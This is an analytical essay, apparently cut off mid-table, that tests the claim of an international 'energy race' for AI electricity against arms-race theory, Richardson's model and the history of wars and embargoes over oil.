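# Will AI Set Off a Race Among Countries for Electricity? The Comparison with Oil

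## The claim and how to test it

The idea of an energy race for artificial intelligence (AI) is that countries will compete for the electricity AI needs, much as they competed for oil in the twentieth century. Some AI companies, officials and analysts hold a version of this view. They reason that AI runs on very large numbers of specialised chips, which need a steady supply of power, so a country short of power will fall behind one with plenty. Others doubt that the comparison with oil fits, since a country can make most of its electricity at home.

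On 27 October 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sent a letter to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called electricity "a strategic asset". He warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2024 against 51 GW in the United States, and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. The slogan "Electrons are the new oil" comes from OpenAI's public post of the same day, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025).

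OpenAI had been making the argument for at least a year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI pitched White House unprecedented data buildout* (2024) reports that in 2024 the company gave officials a document on the economic and security benefits of 5 GW data centres in several states, and competition with China was already part of the pitch. OpenAI used the phrase "Electron Gap" in a September policy blueprint, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025).

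OpenAI stood to gain from what it asked for. When Lehane wrote his letter, the company had announced six US sites in its Stargate data centre programme, with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment, toward a commitment of 10 GW and $500 billion. Lehane asked for tax credits to be extended to AI servers and data centres, grants and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, faster permits, and a federal reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. In the September blueprint, OpenAI also asked for loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American chips. It wanted the government to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can be used to give selected orders priority, for gas turbines and transformers.

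A company with 10 GW to connect benefits from cheap and plentiful power whether or not any foreign government is racing for it. Its figures may still be right, and the Chinese one rests on data from the US Energy Information Administration and OpenAI's own analysis. But the company goes from saying that China builds more power plants to saying that the two countries are in a contest for power, and the figures alone do not support that inference.

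### Capacity, generation and connection

A data centre is a building or campus of servers with its own power supply and cooling. The data centres discussed here house AI compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running a model means using it to answer users' requests. Both use so much electricity that power supply has become a leading concern for anyone planning a large site.

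Engineers describe that supply with two quantities that are easy to confuse. Capacity is the most power a plant can produce, or a site can draw, at one moment. It is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and 1 GW is 1,000 MW. OpenAI equates 1 GW with the needs of a small American city. Bloomberg equates 5 GW with the output of roughly five nuclear reactors, or the needs of almost 3 million homes. According to the blueprint, the whole United States had 1,251 GW of generating capacity, so adding 100 GW a year would mean adding about 8% of the present total every year. That annual addition is also ten times OpenAI's total commitment of 10 GW. Lehane meant the target to cover ordinary demand and the replacement of retiring plants as well as AI, so it doesn't show how much AI alone needs.

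Generation is the electricity produced over a period, and national totals come in terawatt-hours (TWh). Getting from one to the other takes the number of hours in a year, 8,760, and the average share of full capacity in use. For a 1 GW data centre running at 70% on average:

$$1\ \text{GW} \times 0.70 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} = 6{,}132\ \text{GWh} \approx 6.1\ \text{TWh a year}$$

At full draw all year the same site would use 8.8 TWh. OpenAI's 10 GW, at 70%, would come to about 61 TWh.

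The same calculation applies to power plants. A solar farm might average 20% of its capacity over the year because of night and cloud. One gigawatt of solar would then generate about 1.75 TWh a year, and matching the data centre above would take 3.5 GW of panels, plus storage or another source for the night. A nuclear reactor can run near its full capacity for most of the year. Two countries that each add 100 GW therefore gain very different amounts of electricity if one builds solar farms and the other builds reactors. This matters especially for China, whose wind and solar capacity more than doubled in the three years to 2024, according to figures from the research group Ember quoted in the trade publication Utility Dive.

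A country can generate ample electricity and still be unable to deliver it to a new data centre. To draw power from the public network, a site needs a grid connection, meaning both permission and a physical link, and a large connection may require new lines, transformers and switchgear. Lehane complained that lead times for critical equipment often exceed two years, and cited Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a transmission line in the Midwest that took 13 years to complete. Developers therefore track the time to power, which is the time from a data centre's approval until it first runs on electricity. Some shorten it with on-site generation, building power plants at the data centre to supply it directly. OpenAI was planning gas and solar projects of this kind.

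Lehane also proposed that regulators let large users connect before all the grid upgrades are complete, provided they use less power when demand nears the grid's limit, as Texas already allows. Engineers size a grid for its busiest hours, so some of its capacity is idle for much of the year. If data centres can cut their use during those few busy hours, the existing grid can supply more of them, and part of the national "gap" is a matter of grid wiring and the timing of demand. How large that part is would have to be measured, but a long queue for connections needs a different remedy from a shortage of power plants.

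### What counts as a race

People use the word "race" for several different things. One is competition among companies for sites. OpenAI and its competitors all want land with a large grid connection, because whoever gets power two years sooner can sell services two years sooner. These companies may all be in the same country, so they can compete fiercely without any government taking part.

Two countries that add factories, air conditioners and electric cars will also both add power plants for their own reasons, and a chart of their capacity will look like a race even if they aren't competing. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid to compete with China* traces China's approach to building power capacity back two decades, well before ChatGPT. Lehane's letter presents this building as a bid for AI leadership by 2030, but the same sentence describes power capacity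 as the foundation of industrial competitiveness in general, which allows for motives other than AI.

To support the comparison with great-power rivalry, an energy race must be a contest in which governments expand or secure energy supply for AI because rival governments are doing so. The claim therefore depends on showing that rivalry is the cause, a problem political scientists have spent decades on in studying arms races.

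Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Many build-ups don't meet this definition. A government may arm to help its industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs the weapons whatever other countries do. Huntington's example was the US Navy, which expanded in the 1880s and 1890s with no apparent reference to any other power. He also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many countries. He argued that it was either not a race, because the countries were not responding to each other, or a sum of separate two-country antagonisms. By the same standard, anyone who claims that "the world" is racing for electricity has to identify which pairs of countries are racing each other.

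Huntington also argued that states compete over whatever they take to be the direct source of power at the time. That was money in the age of mercantilism and territory in the eighteenth century, when more land meant more people and bigger armies. Arms races became common only after standing forces and industry had become the direct source of power. By this reasoning, governments would race for electricity only if they believed that it determines who leads in AI and that leading in AI determines much else.

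In practice, it is hard to tell whether a country is responding to a rival or making a domestic decision. Perlego's *The Arms Race*, a collection of excerpts, includes the opening of a 1971 article in which the strategist Colin Gray called this "extremely difficult". Gray added that a competitor probably cannot risk ignoring a rival's build-up just because he believes it is inward-looking. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the same mechanism as the security dilemma, in which a state retaliates because it does not know the other's true intentions. China's new power plants, for example, may serve Chinese factories and still alarm Washington. The United States would then be reacting to China, but China would not be reacting to any rival, so this would not be a full race.

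Gray (1982) had become more sceptical, and suggested in *Understanding the Arms Race* that theory had made so little progress because the concept of an arms race was "mainly metaphor". Soviet forces had grown in step with the five-year plans and through bureaucratic inertia. Soviet planners took far more notice of the overall level of American defence effort than of any single American weapon, so their reactions showed up in total budgets and small tactical adjustments, but seldom in major programmes. Gray still thought there was an arms race, but one in which the United States had chosen to move more slowly than the Soviet Union.

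China also plans its economy in five-year cycles. If Gray's pattern holds, a Chinese response to American data centres would appear in the totals of a later plan, perhaps years later, and anyone looking for a quick response to a particular campus in Texas would miss it. Gray also complained that campaigners had used crude action-reaction theory to argue against particular weapons. The same warning applies to companies that use a foreign build-up to argue for particular subsidies.

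### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the standard mathematical model of two rivals reacting to each other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as a pair of equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

In Richardson's version, x and y are the arms of two countries. For electricity, let them be the capacity that countries A and B add each year, in gigawatts. The left side of the first equation is how fast A's yearly additions change. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's building, and *k* sets how strongly A speeds up in response. The term *ax* slows A down. Richardson called it fatigue, and for power plants it would stand for cost and for shortages of workers and equipment. The constant *g* is a steady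 push that does not depend on what B is building. Richardson used it for standing grievances, but for electricity it would mostly be domestic demand. The second equation has the same three parts for B.

If two identical countries have *a* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 10, their building rates stop changing when 0 = 0.5*y* − *x* + 10. Since the countries are identical, *x* equals *y*, so 0.5*x* = 10 and each adds 20 GW a year. Home demand accounts for 10 GW of that, and each country adds the remaining 10 GW only in response to the other.

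If neither country reacts to the other (*k* = 0) but both have stronger home demand (*g* = 20), the condition becomes 0 = −*x* + 20, and each again adds 20 GW a year. An observer with only the construction figures could not tell this case from a race.

Smith describes this as an identification problem, and Richardson's own evidence has it. Richardson found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and he took this as support. But exponential growth can just as well come from processes inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third. Later researchers estimated the equations on many pairs of states and found limited support for stable relationships of this type. India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 were one of the better cases, but even that pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear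 powers. Results also change with the choice of measure and statistical method, so a researcher can keep trying different ones until the results fit what he already thought.

The model does indicate where to look, though. Suppose country B's home demand jumps by 6 GW a year, for a reason that has nothing to do with A. Solving the two equations again gives:

| | Both countries before | Country B after | Country A after |
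|---|---|---|---|
| With reaction (*k* = 0.5) | 20 GW a year | 28 GW a year | 24 GW a year |
| Without reaction (*k* = 0) | 20 GW a year | 26 GW a year | 20 GW a year |

Country A's own needs have not changed, so its extra 4 GW can only be a response to B. The evidence of a race is therefore how much a country's capacity changes after a rival's does, since the level of capacity alone doesn't show whether there is a race. Real shocks seldom affect only one country. The AI boom reached the United States and China at nearly the same time and raised domestic demand in both.

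In the model, the outcome also depends heavily on the strength of the reaction, *k*. For identical countries the settled rate is *g*/(*a* − *k*). With *g* = 10 and *a* = 1, raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the settled rate from 20 GW to 50 GW a year. At *k* = 1 there is no settled rate, because each increase provokes another at least as large. People who predict a spiral are in effect assuming that *k* is large, but nobody can determine *k* from a chart of power plants.

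### The five tests

Because building rates are so ambiguous, the question needs five tests: need, effort, reaction, rivalry and denial. Need is the motive for an energy race, and effort and reaction together make one. Rivalry and denial determine whether it resembles the struggle over oil, because two countries could race hard by building power plants on their own soil, without taking anything from each other.

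Two naval build-ups of the late nineteenth century, compared in a history of the arms trade that Perlego excerpts, illustrate that last distinction. Chile and Argentina bought warships for prestige, and they could settle their rivalry quickly and peacefully because no vital interest was at stake. Japan armed to dominate Korea, and fought China and then Russia. Both build-ups were competitive, but only in Japan's case could one country take what was at stake and leave the others without it.

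**Need** means that a shortage of electricity limits a country's AI compute, so more electricity would lead to more compute. The clearest sign would be chips sitting idle in finished buildings because they lack power, or companies paying far above the usual price to get power sooner. A local queue for power can produce the same signs without a national shortage. One utility may keep a site waiting for years while similar sites open two states away, and developers sometimes lengthen the queue by applying in several places for a project they intend to build once. The limit may also be chips, money or planning permission, in which case building more power plants would not increase compute.

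**Effort** is present when the state builds or pays for more than domestic demand explains. The signs are public money, state orders, or spare capacity that a government holds for AI. Ordinary economic growth is what is most often mistaken for effort. *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings 1974) defined an arms race as requiring armaments to grow at least 5% a year for three years, with the rival matching the increase within one year plus the time needed to field the weapons. Measured by defence spending, the whole period from 1947 to 1973 just qualified, with growth of about 6% a year for the United States and 5 to 7% for the Soviet Union. Relative to national output, spending over the same period did not look like a race. For electricity, a 5% rule alone would classify any two fast-growing economies as being in a race.

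Jennings also left out half of the extra American spending on the Korean and Vietnam wars, because part of it was aimed at other enemies. A similar test for electricity has to subtract much more. It must exclude the share due to factories, heating, vehicles and the replacement of old plants before attributing the rest to AI.

A country shows **reaction** when it changes its plans because a rival has changed its own. The best evidence is a dated decision in which a government raises a target or a budget after a rival's move, with records showing that the move was the reason. Before the First World War, Britain made this kind of reaction an explicit rule by requiring its fleet to be as large as the next two navies combined. Two things are commonly mistaken for reaction. The first is a shared cause that affects every country's plans. The strategist Barry Buzan, summarised in another of Perlego's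 excerpts, argued that advancing technology makes states behave much as if they were racing, even without most other pressures, and an AI boom could have that effect on power planning everywhere. The second is rhetoric, since a minister who already wants new power stations has a strong reason to mention China, and a lobbyist has an even stronger one. In a full race, each country must also react to the other.

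**Rivalry** means that one country's gain in supply leaves less for another. A new reactor in Guangdong takes no electricity from Ohio, but countries could be rivals for the turbines used in power plants. If a few factories make all the turbines and have sold their output years ahead, an order from one country delays deliveries to another. OpenAI headed its request for priority equipment "US First-In-Line", which assumes that buyers are waiting in line. Evidence of rivalry would be higher prices or longer waits for other buyers soon after one country places large orders. A temporary shortage could be mistaken for lasting rivalry, since manufacturers may expand and end it. Rivalry over AI leadership could also be mistaken for rivalry over electricity, but electricity isn't necessarily scarce even if only one country can lead in AI.

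**Denial** goes further and means using an export ban, purchase, blockade or force to stop another country from getting a supply. It works best at a chokepoint, which is a place, firm or product that a supply depends on and few others can replace. The signs are usually public, such as a ban, a ship turned back or a power station on fire, but the motive is harder to establish. Governments also restrict exports to hold down prices at home or to punish another country in an unrelated dispute, and armies attack power stations for reasons that have nothing to do with computing. A ban on selling AI chips is also denial, but it withholds AI compute, not electricity.

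### What each kind of evidence can show

The available evidence bears on these tests very unevenly.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| History of oil and uranium | What rivalry and denial looked like when states competed for a fuel | Whether electricity for AI works the same way |
| Theory | Which supplies one country can take from another | Whether any government acts on it |
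| Forecasts and cost models | How much power AI may use and what a shortage would cost, which bears on need | Effort or reaction; many forecasts also rest on companies' announced plans |
| Government policy | Dates, money and stated reasons, which bear on effort and reaction | Whether the stated reason was the real one, or whether anything gets built |
| Power plants built | The actual size of the effort | The motive, for the reason in Richardson's model |
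| Trade in fuel, equipment and electricity | Rivalry in prices and waiting times; denial in bans | Whether AI caused the shortage |
| Gulf data centres in the 2026 war | Whether an enemy will strike AI sites or their power supply | How often this would happen elsewhere |

In a race, countries react to one another, and no single row of the table can establish that. Policy papers give dates and reasons but take little effort to write. Power plants are expensive, so a government that pays for one is serious about it, but the plant alone doesn't show the motive. The most convincing case would be a government that raises its target in a policy paper after a rival's move, followed by new plants that domestic demand does not explain.

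## Historical evidence: competition for oil

Oil meets the tests of rivalry and denial more clearly than any other fuel. Oil burned by one navy is unavailable to another, and both Germany in 1917 and the United States in 1941 tried to cut off oil to a country whose fleet depended on it. But for most of the twentieth century governments bought their oil, and they seized foreign oilfields in only a few cases. How far the comparison with electricity holds depends on what made those cases different.

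### Britain's navy and Mesopotamia

At the start of the 20th century the Royal Navy burned coal. Britain had so much of it that coal made up 85% of the country's export tonnage in 1913. Oil gave ships a higher top speed, faster acceleration and longer range. Admiral John Fisher, who led the Navy from 1904 to 1910, wanted those advantages over the growing German fleet, and Winston Churchill extended the conversion to oil after he took charge of the Admiralty in 1911. Britain's need for foreign oil was thus a consequence of its competition with Germany in warships.

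In May 1914 the British government bought 51% of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which held a sixty-year concession from the shah, dating from 1901, that gave it the exclusive right to find and produce oil. In *British Vulnerability and the Conquest of Mesopotamia*, the political scientist Rosemary Kelanic (2020) attributes the purchase to commercial terms rather than the start of a national oil strategy. Anglo-Persian had asked for money in 1912, when it faced tough competition from Royal Dutch-Shell, and had argued that national security required an all-British company. The Admiralty refused, and changed its mind only when the company offered very favourable long-term fuel contracts. The firm seeking the money made the security argument, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter.

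Persia supplied only about 15% of the Navy's fuel during the First World War. By 1917 Britain was buying nearly 90% of its petroleum from the United States, and all of it had to cross the Atlantic. That February Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. According to Kelanic, British stocks of fuel oil fell from five months' consumption in February to two months' in May. In July the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, warned that the fleet would be immobile by September without another 300,000 tons of oil. American oil exports to Britain more than doubled, from 1.33 million tons in 1916 to 2.75 million in 1917, while convoys reduced losses to submarines and the Navy restricted its ships' movements.

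The historian Anand Toprani rejects much of this story in *Roundtable 13-4* (2021), by Karam, Ashford and colleagues, a discussion of recent books on oil and war. He says Britain and France overstated their requirements to build up reserves. Tankers were scarce partly because Standard Oil of New Jersey had moved its tankers to the Far East to win back customers from Shell, and the supposed crisis ended when those ships returned. If Toprani is right, Balfour's warning was partly a bargaining position, and 1917 is poor evidence that an oil blockade can nearly defeat a great power. Britain still depended on one foreign supplier, and its officials set out to change that.

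British officials looked to Mesopotamia, then Ottoman territory and now Iraq. In June 1915, a government committee had recommended that Britain control the region as far north as Mosul, partly for its suspected oil. Yet in 1916 Britain assigned Mosul to France in the secret Sykes-Picot agreement, so oil evidently did not yet override other aims. Opinion shifted over the next two years, partly under the industry's influence. According to the historian Helmut Mejcher, people "with knowledge of oil production" privately told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the War Cabinet, that future supplies were very uncertain and that the largest potential fields lay in Persia and Mesopotamia.

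British troops occupied Mosul on 10 November 1918, eleven days after the armistice with the Ottoman Empire. According to the Open University's account, Britain began to fully appreciate the province's oil reserves only after the war. That need not contradict the earlier reports, since officials could want the oil without knowing how much there was. According to Kelanic, British officials also accepted a serious risk of splitting the alliance and of a conflict with the United States over the Ottoman lands.

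Britain and France settled their part of the quarrel by agreeing to share the oil. France let Mosul go to the British mandate, and under the San Remo agreement of 1920 it received a quarter share in the company that was to produce the oil. American companies, which had been left out, protested with their government's support and joined under the Red Line Agreement of 1928. The partners promised not to seek oil separately inside a line drawn around most of the former Ottoman Empire, which kept the region's oil in the hands of a few Western firms.

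### Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1942

In 1940 the United States produced about 4 million barrels of oil a day, over 60% of the world's output, according to JPT's *A Study of the Role of Oil in World War II*. Germany produced 10,000 barrels a day and Japan 7,000. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and was buying 80% of its oil (Financial History, 2020) from the United States, which opposed its expansion. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt imposed sanctions that cut off the oil.

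Japan had begun making synthetic oil in 1937. According to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, a weaker source than the others here, a secret Japanese study in August 1941 concluded that synthetic production would not come close to meeting the country's needs before 1943 or 1944. Roosevelt's embargo had limited how long Japan would be able to fight. The Japanese navy judged that lack of oil justified a war, and wanted to fight before new American warships gave the United States an overwhelming force in the Pacific. In December, while it still had enough oil to fight, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and over the following months it took the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

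Japan held the fields but failed to protect its tankers with convoys, and by late 1943 it could no longer bring home the oil it needed. Its motive also went beyond oil. Toprani says that no historian of Imperial Japan would now call Pearl Harbor the start of an "oil war", and that they would call it a desperate attempt to keep what Japan had gained in China since 1931. On that reading, Japan needed so much oil because of the war in China, and that need explains when and in which direction it attacked.

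Germany tried several other ways of getting oil before it tried to conquer the oilfields of the Caucasus. It built a synthetic fuel industry that turned coal into oil. Financial History lists the other sources Germany added between 1938 and 1940: Austria's oil, a pact with the Soviet Union, the Galician fields in Poland, stockpiles in France and the Netherlands, and finally an alliance with Romania. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, it lost its Soviet supply, and its army was using more fuel than ever. In the summer of 1942 it launched an offensive toward the Caucasus. German troops reached the smaller fields at Maikop but found the wells wrecked, and they never reached Baku, the centre of Soviet production.

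The offensive consumed fuel and trained men that Germany could not replace. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXI-48*, the historian Gregory Brew accepts that oil was important in the 1942 turn toward the Caucasus, and stresses that planners had to consider transporting oil as well as producing it. Oil does not explain the whole German war in the east, though. Toprani warns that an explanation based only on oil leaves out the racial aims of Nazi ideology.

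### The embargo of 1973 and the Persian Gulf

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria, Arab producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands to press those governments to withdraw support from Israel. The ban on particular countries worked badly because buyers could redirect other producers' oil to them. But the cut in total output hurt every importer, and the world price roughly quadrupled within a few months. The United States had limited imports to 9% of demand from 1959 to protect its own producers, but by the 1970s it was more exposed because domestic wells no longer met its needs.

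The importers' answer was a joint insurance scheme. In November 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks and to share oil in a severe shortage. The required stock has long stood at 90 days of net imports. That protects a country for longer than it may seem to, because an embargo seldom stops everything. If a member loses 20% of its imports, the stock can fill the gap for

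$$\frac{90\ \text{days}}{0.20} = 450\ \text{days},$$

provided that the country can pump the oil out fast enough. In 1975 the United States set up its own store, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the model for the materials reserve that Lehane requested.

President Jimmy Carter went further in January 1980, a month after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, declaring that the United States would use force against any outside power that tried to take control of the Persian Gulf. The energy scholar Emma Ashford thinks this policy, known as the Carter Doctrine, was easy to justify at the time, since a large share of the world's oil came from the Gulf and most of it went to the United States and its allies. Roger Stern, in *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy*, uses declassified papers from Carter's presidential library to argue that the doctrine was based on a mistaken belief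 in oil scarcity, and that the National Security Council persuaded the president.

The policy lasted long after the Soviet threat had gone. Ashford cites an estimate that the United States spent as much as $6.8 trillion between 1980 and 2007 to keep Gulf oil flowing. In January 2020 the United States still had about 80,000 service members in the region. By then China imported far more Gulf oil than Western countries did, so in Ashford's view the policy had come to subsidize another rival.

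Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when it was deep in debt from its war with Iran and its oil income was falling. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were pushing prices down by pumping more than their quotas in OPEC, the exporters' cartel. In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, the political scientist Emily Meierding (2020) relies on records that American forces captured in 2003. She concludes that Saddam Hussein thought the United States had engineered the crisis to remove him, and saw conquest as his only remaining way to survive. Jeff Colgan, also a political scientist, gives more weight to the oil itself and notes in the roundtable that Iraqi troops also briefly entered an oil-rich part of Saudi Arabia.

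Iraq was an oil exporter with no shortage of fuel. It wanted less oil on the market and a higher price for its own. A US-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait in early 1991, and international sanctions then restricted its exports for years.

### The methods governments used

The methods in these cases differed in how much oil they kept from other countries. A stockpile takes oil off the market only while a government is filling it. A state shareholding, like Britain's in Anglo-Persian, can secure a supply contract and keep the company out of foreign hands. A concession shuts competitors out of a field for decades, and an alliance with a producer keeps the field out of an enemy's hands in wartime. Embargoes and blockades deny other countries oil outright. Conquest takes the supply and denies it to everyone else, and it was the rarest method because it cost the most.

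Shares and concessions last only as long as the local government allows. Iran nationalised the company's fields in 1951. After Iran's prime minister, Mohammed Mossadegh, was overthrown, the British had to accept a 40% share in a new consortium. According to Toprani, they were well paid for losing their monopoly, receiving about $600 million from their partners and $70 million from Iran. Toprani counts the 1914 shareholding as a form of control over foreign oil. Kelanic disagrees because governments have so often seized foreign companies' property. In her view, control depends on which state holds the territory.

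Most American influence over Middle Eastern oil after 1945 also came through business. In 1947 the government supported the "Great Oil Deals", a series of commercial agreements in Saudi Arabia, Iran, Kuwait and Iraq intended to supply Europe and Japan. Washington wanted its allies to have more oil, so increasing production served its strategy better than excluding anyone.

### Does oil cause wars?

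Scholars seem to contradict each other on how often wars involve oil, mostly because they count different things. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), Colgan estimates that between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 were connected to oil. Meierding finds that, over almost a century, states fought no classic oil wars.

Colgan's policy brief *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* (2013) sets out the eight mechanisms behind his estimate. In a resource war, a state tries to take reserves by force. In "petro-aggression", oil income protects an aggressive leader from opposition at home, so foreign adventures are less risky for him. Oil money also pays for insurgencies abroad, and civil wars in producing countries draw in outsiders. States clash over shipping lanes and pipelines, or fight to stop another state from dominating the oil market, as the United States did over Kuwait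 in 1991. Less directly, foreign workers in oil states become a grievance that helps extremists recruit, and importers who court an exporter may block joint action on security.

Colgan says that people often exaggerate the threat of resource wars, which are the only one of his eight mechanisms in which a country fights to obtain oil. A range as wide as a quarter to a half leaves much to judgement about what counts as a connection to oil, and a war with such a connection might have happened anyway. Petro-aggression depends on large export profits and a particular kind of government. Colgan's data contain 129 years of rule by revolutionary governments in oil states between 1945 and 2001, and Kelanic points out that 103 of them fall in 1973 or later. Colgan later wrote in *Oil Probably Won't Cause a War with Iran* (2019) that countries often resolve oil disputes peacefully, and that the dangerous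 ones are those that worsen some other quarrel.

Glaser (2013), in *How Oil Influences U.S. National Security*, catalogued the ways in which oil needs, including those of countries other than the United States, could lead to military conflict. He did not count wars or estimate how often each mechanism occurs. One mechanism is that a state's armed forces may depend on oil that an enemy can cut off. Another, described in OxCarre's 2013 notice of the article, is an "access-driven security dilemma", in which one state's military measures to protect its oil threaten another state's forces. For example, if China builds a navy to guard its tankers, its neighbours may arm in response, even if no one wants another country's oil. Glaser thought that the dangers in the Gulf had mostly declined and that new ones were growing in Northeast Asia.

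In *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020), Kelanic uses two variables to explain when a great power will try to take oil by force. The petroleum deficit is the gap between the oil a state needs for its strategic aims and the oil it produces at home. Disruptibility is how easily an enemy could stop its imports. In practice, this means by blockade, because sanctions are easy to evade in a global market. As both rise, a state moves from self-sufficiency (stockpiles, more drilling, synthetic fuel) to indirect control through friendly producers, and finally to direct control by conquest.

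She tested this on eleven full cases and two baseline ones, as PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, counts them, from Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States. Besides tracing each decision through the historical record, she used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for testing which conditions are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Each case gets a score between 0 and 1 on each condition, and the score for having both conditions is the lower of the two:

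$$\text{deficit AND disruptibility} = \min(\text{deficit},\ \text{disruptibility})$$

A country with a deficit of 0.9 might have a disruptibility of only 0.2 because its imports arrive overland from an ally. Its joint score would be 0.2. The theory predicts that this country would take mild measures, and that one scoring 0.9 on both would be willing to consider conquest. Kelanic found that states took special measures only when both conditions were substantial, and that the measures grew more severe as the conditions increased.

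The theory fits Britain after 1917 and Japan in 1941, though four countries make a small sample. Toprani objects that states often pursued several strategies at once, as Germany did with synthetic fuel and Romanian oil. Kelanic answers that her theory predicts only the most a state is willing to do. A mix of less drastic measures is therefore consistent with the theory, but conquest by a state with secure oil would count against it. Colgan's criticism is more serious for applying the theory today. He argues that it does not account for how much harder empire has become since 1918, as the United States discovered in Iraq after 2003.

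Meierding began with more than 600 militarised disputes between states from 1912 to 2010, which range from border violations to world wars. About 180 took place over territory that contained oil or gas, or that people believed did. She examined what the two sides were fighting about and sorted the disputes into types:

| Type | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red herring | A conflict on oil-bearing land, mainly for other reasons | More than 85% of the 180 | Chaco War, 1932–35; Iran–Iraq War, 1980–88 |
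| Oil spat | A minor clash, largely over oil | About 20 | Greece and Turkey; China and Vietnam |
| Oil campaign | An attack on oilfields during a war that began for other reasons | A few | Mosul; the Dutch East Indies; the Caucasus |
| Oil gambit | A severe attack on an oil producer for wider political reasons | 1 | Kuwait, 1990 |
| Classic oil war | A severe conflict driven largely by the desire for oil | 0 | None |

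Her explanation is that countries rarely profit from seizing oil. An invasion can wreck the wells, a hostile population can make occupation expensive, other states may retaliate, and foreign companies are reluctant to invest in conquered fields. Countries that buy oil avoid these problems. Meierding's *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* (2020) adds that other resources may also rarely cause wars, citing a study by Aaron Wolf that found seven skirmishes over water between 1918 and 1994, but no water wars.

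Both Ashford and Colgan think her definition wrongly excludes some oil wars. Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies brought new countries into the fighting, and Colgan sees no reason why Kuwait should fail her own definition. But even if Mosul, the East Indies, the Caucasus and Kuwait all qualify, oil wars are still rare, at four cases in 180, or about 2%. The percentage measures how often states fought for oil, not how much damage resulted, and two of the four cases were part of the Second World War.

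It also agrees with Kelanic's theory better than the two books' titles suggest. In an oil campaign, the fighting has already closed the market or threatens to, and armies are using far more fuel than in peacetime. Kelanic expects states to take oil by force under these conditions. In peacetime, importers have usually had a cheaper alternative to force.

Meierding does name one way this could change. If leaders believe that other countries will seize oil, they may restrict trade to protect their own supply. That makes oil harder for everyone to buy, and eventually some government may really have no alternative to force. A government that took "Electrons are the new oil" literally could start a similar process.

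### Can the market replace lost oil?

Whether importers have an alternative depends on how well the market copes with a sudden loss of oil. In *Protecting "The Prize"*, Gholz and Press (2010) examined every major disruption since 1973 and identified four ways the oil market adapts, including the use of spare production capacity and flexible tanker fleets. They concluded that these adaptations can compensate for almost any shock, and that the United States could defend its interests with fewer forces in the Gulf.

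They allowed three exceptions: one power gaining control of a large part of the Gulf's reserves, instability in Saudi Arabia, and a blockage of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf oil reaches the sea. Michael Levi (2013), in *The Enduring Vulnerabilities of Oil Markets*, accepted much of the argument but thought the Saudi and Hormuz exceptions were too narrow. Gholz replied that spare capacity was plentiful, since OPEC's leaders keep some to punish members who cheat on their quotas, and that tanker companies can change their routes. The Hormuz exception mattered in 2026, when the strait's closure caused what an expert on WHYY's *Why the US hasn't felt big impacts from Strait of Hormuz crisis* called the largest disruption in history.

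People who see oil supply as fragile stress that even small losses can be serious. The National Interest's *Lessons from 20 Years of Oil Crisis Simulations* (2026) quotes the former defence secretary Robert Gates, who said at a 2005 simulation that losing "a relatively small amount of oil" would be enough to cause huge damage. The founder of the campaign group that ran the simulation wrote the article. The simulation's designers also chose the disruption, so it is better evidence of how officials respond to a crisis than of how the market would. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that markets cushion disruptions more than policymakers realise, but governments still add their own measures as insurance.

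The two sides are partly worried about different things. Ashford, discussing Kelanic's book in the roundtable, separates vulnerability to high prices from vulnerability to losing supply. A country that produces its own oil still pays the world price, so a distant crisis can hurt its economy, but its military still has fuel. A country that imports oil through waters an enemy controls may be unable to buy it at any price. Gholz and Press's evidence comes from the decades after 1973, when no great power was blockading another. It is strong evidence about prices and shortages in peacetime, but it does not settle what would happen in a war between great powers.

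### When competition became coercive

The cases suggest five conditions that made oil useful for coercion. None is specific to oil, so they can serve as a checklist for other resources.

| Condition | What to check for another resource | Where it held for oil | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home supply falls far short of need | Demand in a crisis, minus what the country can produce itself | Britain in 1917; Japan in 1941 | The United States in 1941 |
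| Substitutes would come too late | How many months stocks last, against how many it takes to build an alternative | Japan in 1941, with synthetic fuel two or three years away | IEA members in a partial cut-off |
| Few other sellers | The share that comes from one supplier or a united group, and the spare capacity elsewhere | Japan in 1941, with 80% from the United States | The United States in 1973, which could buy from others |
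| A rival can close the route | Whether the supply crosses a sea, border or chokepoint within the rival's reach | Britain in 1917 | Germany's overland imports from Romania |
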